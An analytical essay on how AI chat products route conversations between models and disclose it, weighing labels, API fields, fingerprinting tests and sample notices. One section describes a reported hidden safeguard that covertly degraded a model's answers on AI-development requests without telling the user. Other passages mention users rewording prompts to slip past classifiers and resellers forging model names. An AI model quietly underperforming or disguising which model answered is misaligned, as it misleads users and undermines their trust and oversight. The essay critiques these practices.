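Suppose every model names itself correctly. In turn 5 of the sample conversation, the user asks which model is active, and model A answers that it is model A. The user will probably conclude that model A also wrote the earlier reply about sleeplessness, but model B wrote it.

This error is built into safety routing, because a question about which model is answering contains no distress and so isn't sent to model B. Users who check after a sensitive reply will therefore tend to reach the ordinary model and conclude that nothing unusual happened. They would get the right answer if the router also considered earlier messages and kept the user with model B. They could also ask in the sensitive message itself, but few people would think of that while in distress.

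A more careful user could ask model A who wrote the reply in turn 4. Model A's transcript labels that reply the same way as its own replies, so it would have to guess from the text. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models a text and asked them to pick the family of the model that wrote it. Many recognised their own family more than 90 per cent of the time. Overall, models picked the correct family about 34 per cent of the time when the text came from a model released before their own training data ended, and 15 per cent when it came from a newer one.

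Two models behind one company's router, A and B, often belong to the same family. If A is best at recognizing text from its own family, that skill would lead it to mistake B's reply for its own, especially if B had picked up A's style from earlier turns.

The company can warn the model that others may have written some of the replies. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of a documentation page, reproduces a system prompt telling Claude that users can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages that claim to come from a different model may be accurate. This should stop Claude from wrongly correcting a true statement by another model. It wouldn't help with turn 4, because model B never mentioned its name. To answer reliably about earlier turns, model A would need a transcript with a model's name beside each reply. The product could also show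 those names to the user directly.

### Labels and model fields

A label under a reply stays there, so a user in turn 6 can check which model answered in turn 4. In August 2025, ChatGPT users could hover over "Regenerate" to see which model had written a reply, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle auto fast and thinking modes*. When a blocked request falls back to another model, the Claude app labels the reply with the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

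A label is the company's own account of what ran on its servers, so the user has to trust that the company is honest and that the app displays its records correctly. At least one of the two ChatGPT apps that showed different labels for the same message must have displayed the records incorrectly.

Software developers can get a fuller record. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that each API response has a "model" field that names the model that produced it. When one model refuses and another takes over, the response also contains a marker at the handoff. But for about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send messages in that conversation straight to the fallback model. Those replies have no marker, because no model refused them, so a program that looks only for markers would attribute them to the wrong model.

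Developers can also misidentify the model that answered if they record only the one they requested. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* notes that a router or a fallback can change the model without any action by the developer's code. The UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, Inspect, avoids this error by recording which model served each reply, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

Users who send requests directly to Anthropic have to trust it to fill in the field correctly. Those who go through a reseller also have to trust the reseller, which can forge the field, as Tian points out. Even an accurate name may not reveal what the model was, as happened with "gpt-5-chat-safety".

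### Tests from outside

People outside the company can try to identify a model by how it behaves. Yan and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions about trivial preferences. Asked 20 times to pick a rainbow colour, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 always picked blue, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Flash always picked red. Ten such questions identified the right model among 25 in 99 per cent of trials. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports a similar method that uses forty one-word answers to identify which of 94 models gave them, with 92.5 per cent accuracy. Of the 96 API services it checked, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer.

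These methods are much more accurate than asking for a name, but they too identify only the model answering now. Long conversations can distort the results. When Tian asked Gemma, an open model from Google, for a random digit, it usually gave 3 in a fresh conversation and 7 after a long one. A test calibrated on fresh conversations then wrongly flagged the genuine Gemma every time. A dishonest reseller could also learn to recognise most test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

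Tian designed a test called LINEUP to avoid these problems. It checks an ordinary reply against new replies to the same history:

1. The tester sends the conversation, up to and including the relevant user message, to the named model four times.
2. A classifier scores the four new replies and the original for how closely each resembles that model's writing.
3. If the named model wrote the original, it is equally likely to take any of the five places in the ranking, so it comes last one time in five.
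4. The tester repeats this for other turns and combines the results. Four genuine replies would all come last with a probability of (1/5)⁴, or 0.0016.

All five replies follow the same history, so any style picked up from it should affect a genuine reply and the new ones alike. Tian tested LINEUP on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each with three possible substitutes. After four turns, LINEUP detected 81 per cent of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of the genuine conversations. The 16 extra calls cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

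LINEUP would be much less useful for the sample conversation, where only one reply came from another model. With four comparison replies and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, checking a single turn can catch at most a quarter of substitutions. Adding turns that model A wrote weakens the evidence. In a test with open models, where each later reply had a one-in-four chance of coming from the substitute, LINEUP detected only about 35 per cent of cases after eight turns. It is better at catching a reseller that permanently switches models than a safety router that switches for one message.

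The comparison replies must also come from the genuine model, with the same settings and at nearly the same time. When Tian collected them two to four days late, LINEUP wrongly flagged 3 of 24 genuine Sonnet conversations. ChatGPT users can't normally reproduce its hidden instructions exactly, and OpenAI no longer offers developers the version of GPT-4o that users complained about in 2025.

| Evidence available in turn 6 | Can it show who wrote turn 4? | Whom the user has to trust |
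|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | Only if the transcript names the writer | The company that wrote the prompt, and the model to repeat it correctly |
| A label under the reply | Yes | The company and its app |
| The model field in an API | Yes, if the developer saved it | The company and any reseller |
| Preference questions | No, only who is answering now | Whoever supplied the reference answers |
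| LINEUP | Only weakly, for a single reply | Whoever supplies the named model |

If OpenAI is both the company under suspicion and the only source of the named model, a tester still has to trust OpenAI's API. With an open model, the tester can run the published weights independently. Outside testers could also check a company's labels by pooling replies marked "model A" from many conversations. That could show whether the labels are generally accurate, but a user who wants to know which model wrote a particular reply would still have to rely on its label.

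## What an honest notice of routing would contain

A label under the reply in turn 4 would show the user that model B wrote it. A fuller notice could also include why B wrote it, whether B is good at cover letters, and which model will answer next. It could leave out whether the same individual is still answering, since the company doesn't know and the user doesn't need to know to decide what to do.

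Someone deciding how far to rely on a reply, or what to do after a switch, needs answers to six questions:

1. Which model wrote this reply?
2. Is it the one the user chose?
3. Why did the model change?
4. What will be different about the replies?
5. How long will the change last?
6. What can the user do about it?

If users see only the name of the model that replied, they may not notice that their choice was overridden, because they have forgotten what they picked or assume the model shown in the menu is the one replying. The name also doesn't explain why the override happened, which affects what they can do next. Users who have hit a usage limit can wait, and those whose innocent question set off a safety check can reword it.

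Names also mean little to most people. The Decoder reported that many ChatGPT users don't know the difference between modes such as "standard" and "reasoning", so a notice has to describe in ordinary words what will get better or worse. Users can't guess how long a switch will last, because products differ. OpenAI designed ChatGPT's safety routing to last for one message, while Claude stays on the fallback model for the rest of the conversation.

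OpenAI now covers most of these points for a related case, when an extra safety check delays a reply. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that the check may slow a reply down or withhold it, and that seeing the notice doesn't in itself mean OpenAI has found a violation. Users can sometimes click a button to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI describes as faster but possibly less capable on complex tasks. The checks can apply to a whole account, so activity in Codex can affect ChatGPT, and they end when recent activity no longer meets the criteria. The user decides whether to change models and can find out beforehand what they would lose. But much of this is in a help article, which a user looking at a stalled reply probably hasn't read.

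### Where a user would see it

A standing notice is one that users can read at any time, in the model menu, a help page or a system card. Users can learn from it that routing happens, but not whether it happened for a particular reply.

A notice at the switch appears when the model changes. It can give a reason and some options while the user can still act. It also interrupts the user, so a product can't show many such notices.

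A label on each reply has space for little more than a name, but it stays in place, and people who test models need one on every reply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, but that in 20.9 per cent of the runs a safety check stopped it and Claude Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the run. The score therefore reflects the work of both models, but an outside tester with no record of which model answered would have credited it all to Fable 5.

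Disclosure on request helps only users who already suspect something. The assistant is a poor source for it, because models are unreliable about their own names. A panel showing the server's records would be better, as long as it is easier to find than the model names behind ChatGPT's "Regenerate" button were in 2025.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted partners, but it has extra safeguards. Classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. When a classifier triggered, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the app displayed a notice. According to the launch post, more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no fallback.

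Anthropic handled one subject differently. On page 13 of a 319-page system card, it disclosed that it would limit Fable's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure or designing specialised chips. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026) copied the original. The safeguards "will not be visible to the user", it reads, and "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model". Anthropic listed three methods it might use instead:

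- prompt modification, which changes the text that the model receives;
- steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it runs;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights.

Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. It was worried about speeding up rival developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but they would not stop companies willing to break them.

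Later accounts disagree about what the hidden measure did. WinBuzzer called it a defence against distillation, while Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. Anthropic's text contradicts both. The original passage distinguishes the hidden safeguards from the visible ones against distillation, and it rules out a change of model. The revised system card, dated 11 June, describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". It also reports that early prototypes made running copies of Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in their reasoning and show apparent distress, though the version Anthropic launched didn't increase that distress. So the measure targeted model development, and it worked by weakening the answers of the model the user had chosen. Engadget's description better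 fits the measure that replaced it, although that one was not hidden.

Critics objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the policy "secret sabotage". Ball thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he couldn't trust the best model in the world for work in his own field. He asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier and a visible downgrade for AI research too. Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that other critics feared academics wouldn't be able to benchmark the model.

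Some critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy, and a notice would not address their objections to the restriction. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, thought the restriction would slow research on diseases such as cancer.

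Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". In a longer statement from its developer account, which Willison (2026) posted, the company explained that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them. It said invisible ones could be narrower, which had let it ship quickly with few false positives. From that week, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and the API would return a reason. Lambert had asked for this change, but wrote that it didn't fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

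### What a correct model name can leave out

Under the original policy, a reply could have the right model name on it and still be deliberately worse than the user had reason to expect, so the user would know which model had replied but be misled about how it was behaving.

Fine-tuning is a borderline case. It changes the weights slightly, so a strict reader could say a different model had answered. But a modified prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so no rule about naming models would cover it. Tian's LINEUP test would probably not detect it either, since the same classifier would presumably weaken the comparison replies too.

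The secrecy also affected people whose requests Anthropic never touched. Suppose the safeguard weakened the answers to 1 in 20 of a researcher's requests, and Fable answered 1 in 10 of the others badly without it. Out of 200 requests, 10 would get a deliberately weakened answer and 19 an ordinary bad one. The researcher would have good reason to suspect that any of the 29 had been weakened.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues more broadly that published standards for training a model guarantee little if the company can alter its behaviour afterwards for selected requests. Under Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. The hidden safeguards plausibly conflicted with this instruction. A company could use the same technique on one political party or one person,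 and withdraw it before anybody noticed. Forethought wants companies to publish a "system spec" for the whole product and pledge not to make such hidden changes, so that staff could blow the whistle on a breach.

A notice can't list everything that shapes a reply. Companies usually hide the system prompt, and the blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that every AI company inhibits some outputs in ways users can't see. A notice could reasonably leave out conditions that apply to everybody and disclose those that a classifier switches on. People learn what a model can do by using it, so they already expect the effects of a permanent instruction, but they can't learn to expect a weakness that appears in 3 requests out of 10,000.

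When a company explains what will be different, it has to include changes to how the same model runs. Anthropic could have done this within its naming scheme, which already gives one set of weights two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, depending on the safeguards. A natural third name would have been "Fable 5, limited for this request."

### Three designs compared

| Question | ChatGPT's safety routing, September 2025 | Fable 5's hidden safeguards, June 2026 | Anthropic's later fallback rules |
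|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the reply? | Given on request; a note on some devices by October | Fable 5, correctly | Given in a notice and a label |
| Is it the user's choice? | No, though the menu still showed the chosen model | Yes | No, and the menu changes to match |
| Why did it change? | Explained in a public statement | Explained only in the system card | Subjects listed in a help article; category given in the API |
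| What will be different? | "Extra care" | Not shown to the user affected | A "less capable" model |
| How long will it last? | One message, according to OpenAI | Not stated | The rest of the conversation, unless the user switches back |
| What can the user do? | Not turn it off | Very little, without knowing about it | Switch back, edit and retry, or have Claude pause instead |

OpenAI explained the routing better than the protests suggest, at least by October. In the full note, quoted in Diana's thread, it gave the sensitivity of the conversation as the reason, though some users saw only the name "GPT-5". It did worse at giving users a choice, since Nield found no way to disable the routing.

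Anthropic's rules are the best of the three designs. The launch-week rules, as quoted by Constellation Research, already included the notice and the label for other subjects, and the reversal extended them to model development. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* also describes a setting called "Switch models when a message is flagged", which is on by default. When a user turns it off, a blocked request pauses the conversation, and the user chooses whether to edit the message or send it to a less capable model. Pausing wouldn't suit every kind of routing, since nobody would want a conversation to stop after the message in turn 4.

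Anthropic's design has weaknesses too. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so users can see a notice without having typed anything risky. The help article doesn't guarantee that users will be told what caused it. Because the menu stays on the fallback model, one false alarm can affect the rest of a long conversation. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still in the transcript and can trigger the check again.

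The notice could also be more specific about what the user loses, because "less capable" can mean a small gap or a large one. In the system card, Opus 4.8 scored only 1.6 points below Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, but it scored less than half as much on the hardest part of FrontierCode, another coding test (13.4 against 29.3). Someone in the middle of a difficult software project would want to know that.

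The notice should also tell anyone paying by usage that they may be charged for a blocked request. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic didn't charge for a request that it refused before producing any output. By September 2026 it did charge for refusals over biology, distillation and model development, and it charges separately for the fallback model's reply. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked biology request of 10,000 tokens would cost 10 cents, not counting the fallback model's reply. Anthropic gives a credit for the extra cost of loading the conversation into the second model, but not for the blocked attempt.

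### Reasons to disclose less

Anthropic's argument about probing is a serious one. If Claude announces every fallback, someone can reword a forbidden request twenty times and keep the version that gets through. The company then has to widen the classifier to compensate, which catches more innocent people. The day after the launch, a journalist at Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and was moved to Opus 4.8. One user claimed that Fable would help with research if the prompt contained "for safety reasons" every six words, though thezvi thought such reports were mostly jokes or guesses.

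But hiding a safeguard works best against people who aren't trying to beat it. A well-funded lab can give the model problems with known answers and measure the drop in quality, while a student with one odd result can't. Thezvi accepts the probing argument but still thinks that a visible downgrade in ten times as many cases would have done less harm, because far more people worry about a hidden safeguard than encounter it.

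There is also some evidence that visible safeguards can become more precise. By September 2026, three months after the change, Anthropic listed model development among the categories where its safeguards produced the fewest false positives. That doesn't show how many forbidden requests get through, and Anthropic gave no figures. Its charges for blocked requests are another deterrent to probing, because each attempt costs money.

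A company can also make its safeguards harder to exploit without hiding them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that its cybersecurity classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small bypass reaches only harmless material. Amazon researchers soon found a bypass, and the US government restricted access to the model on 12 June. Anthropic suspended it for everyone until 1 July. The company found that much weaker models could do everything the bypass had allowed. It blocked the technique anyway, although this caused more false alarms in ordinary coding.

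The risk of probing is therefore a good reason to leave out which words the classifier reacted to and how close the score was, but not to let users think that nothing happened. The notice can still give the subject and the model.

The case for not announcing a switch is stronger when someone is in distress. A person who has just said they see no point in anything might take "a different model is answering" as a rejection. There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's updated model handles such messages better, and a clumsy notice could undo some of that benefit.

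Saying nothing doesn't reliably spare people distress, though. The nurse who compared GPT-4o to a favourite pen noticed the change and wrote in *There’s been no official announcement, no consent* that talking to the replacement felt "empty and like a machine". In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a user asked OpenAI for clear labels because people become attached to a model, and called a swap under the same name "a betrayal". Both were posting on a forum, and their reactions may be a poor guide to those of people in a crisis. Until clinicians have tested notices with people who have been through a crisis, the objection is a strong reason to take care over timing and wording, but not to stay silent permanently.

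People also stop reading notices that appear too often. If a 40-message conversation changed model at every other message, it would need about 20 notices, and the user would be closing them unread by the fifth. This is a decisive objection to a pop-up at every switch but a much weaker one to labels, which users can ignore until they want to know something. A product could interrupt users only when it overrides their choice, switches for safety or moves them to a noticeably weaker model. People found even the paragraph on page 13 of the system card within hours and told others about it, but they couldn't tell from it whether their own answers had been weakened.

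The last objection is that most switches are trivial. This is true for someone on an Auto setting who asks for a synonym, and a notice would be a nuisance. But the company decides what counts as trivial. Turley's comparison of safety routing with routing for hard questions suggests that OpenAI saw the 2025 switches as routine, while many subscribers did not. Khraishi and colleagues also found that the same pair of models could be interchangeable on one task and quite different on another. The objection is a good reason not to interrupt people in Auto mode, but a small grey label is unobtrusive enough to show on every switch, so the company needn't guess which ones matter.

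### Three sample notices

For an Auto mode, the main text belongs in the menu, where the user makes the choice:

> Auto picks a model for each message, weighing quality, speed and our costs. One conversation can include replies from several models. The name under each reply shows which one wrote it. You can stay with one model by choosing it from this menu.

A short label, such as "Model A (fast)", would then appear under each reply. The word in brackets helps people who don't recognize the model's name. The notice mentions "our costs" because saving money is one of the main reasons for routing, and leaving it out would suggest that every choice is for the user's benefit. The notice doesn't promise the "best" model because the company would have to be able to prove that claim. If usage limits or safety checks can override a manual choice, the last sentence of the notice needs to say so.

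The next notice is for an overridden choice. It appears above the new reply, after a biology student's question about bacteria has set off a safety check:

> You chose Model A, but Model B wrote this reply. An automatic check flagged something in this conversation as possible laboratory work. The check sometimes flags harmless questions. Model B is less reliable on long technical problems. It will keep answering here until you switch back.
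>
> Edit and retry · Switch back to Model A · Next time, pause instead

The notice opens with the user's choice because the company has overruled that choice. "Something in this conversation" is more accurate than "your message", since the cause may be a file or a search result. The notice names the subject specifically enough to help an honest user reword the question, but it doesn't identify the phrase that triggered the check. The sentence about harmless questions serves the same purpose as OpenAI's assurance that a check isn't a finding of guilt. The company should include the sentence about reliability only if it has tested the two models. If it hasn't, it could honestly say, "We haven't compared the two on this kind of question."

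In turn 4, the notice goes below the reply in small type, so that the crisis line number comes first:

> Model B wrote this reply. We use it for some conversations about sleep, mood and safety. It can read what you wrote earlier, so you don't need to repeat anything. Model A will usually answer when you go back to your letter.
>
> About this change

This user hadn't picked a model, so there is no override to report. The notice leaves out "because you seem distressed" because most people who see it may not be distressed, as the earlier calculation of false alarms suggests, and those who are may not want software to tell them so. "Some conversations" is more accurate than "messages like this one" because earlier messages may have affected the routing. OpenAI, for example, trains ChatGPT to look for signs of risk in the surrounding context.

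OpenAI's phrase "extra care" would imply that other replies get less care, and "specialist" might suggest a human therapist. The sentence about not repeating anything is the most useful to the user at that moment, and it is true under every theory of what the assistant is. The notice includes "usually" because a router might keep the user with model B. The link leads to the full explanation and any choice of model the company allows. If the company allows none, the page should make that clear.

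All these notices avoid "I". "I've switched to a different model" implies an individual that continues while its model changes, which Chalmers could accept but Beckmann and Butlin would not. "I'm a new assistant" makes the opposite assumption, that a new individual has taken over. "We" and "our" refer to the company, which set up the router and can be held responsible for it. The product should take the names from its server records and display the notice outside the reply, so that nobody thinks the model wrote it.

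A model can still use "I" within a reply. A user can understand "I'd cut the second sentence" without knowing what "I" refers to. The reference matters in turn 5, when model A finds a promise in the transcript that model B made. If the company also labels each reply in the transcript with the name of the model that wrote it, model A can keep the promise without claiming to have made it: "Model B said it would ask how you were before we finished the letter. How are you doing?"
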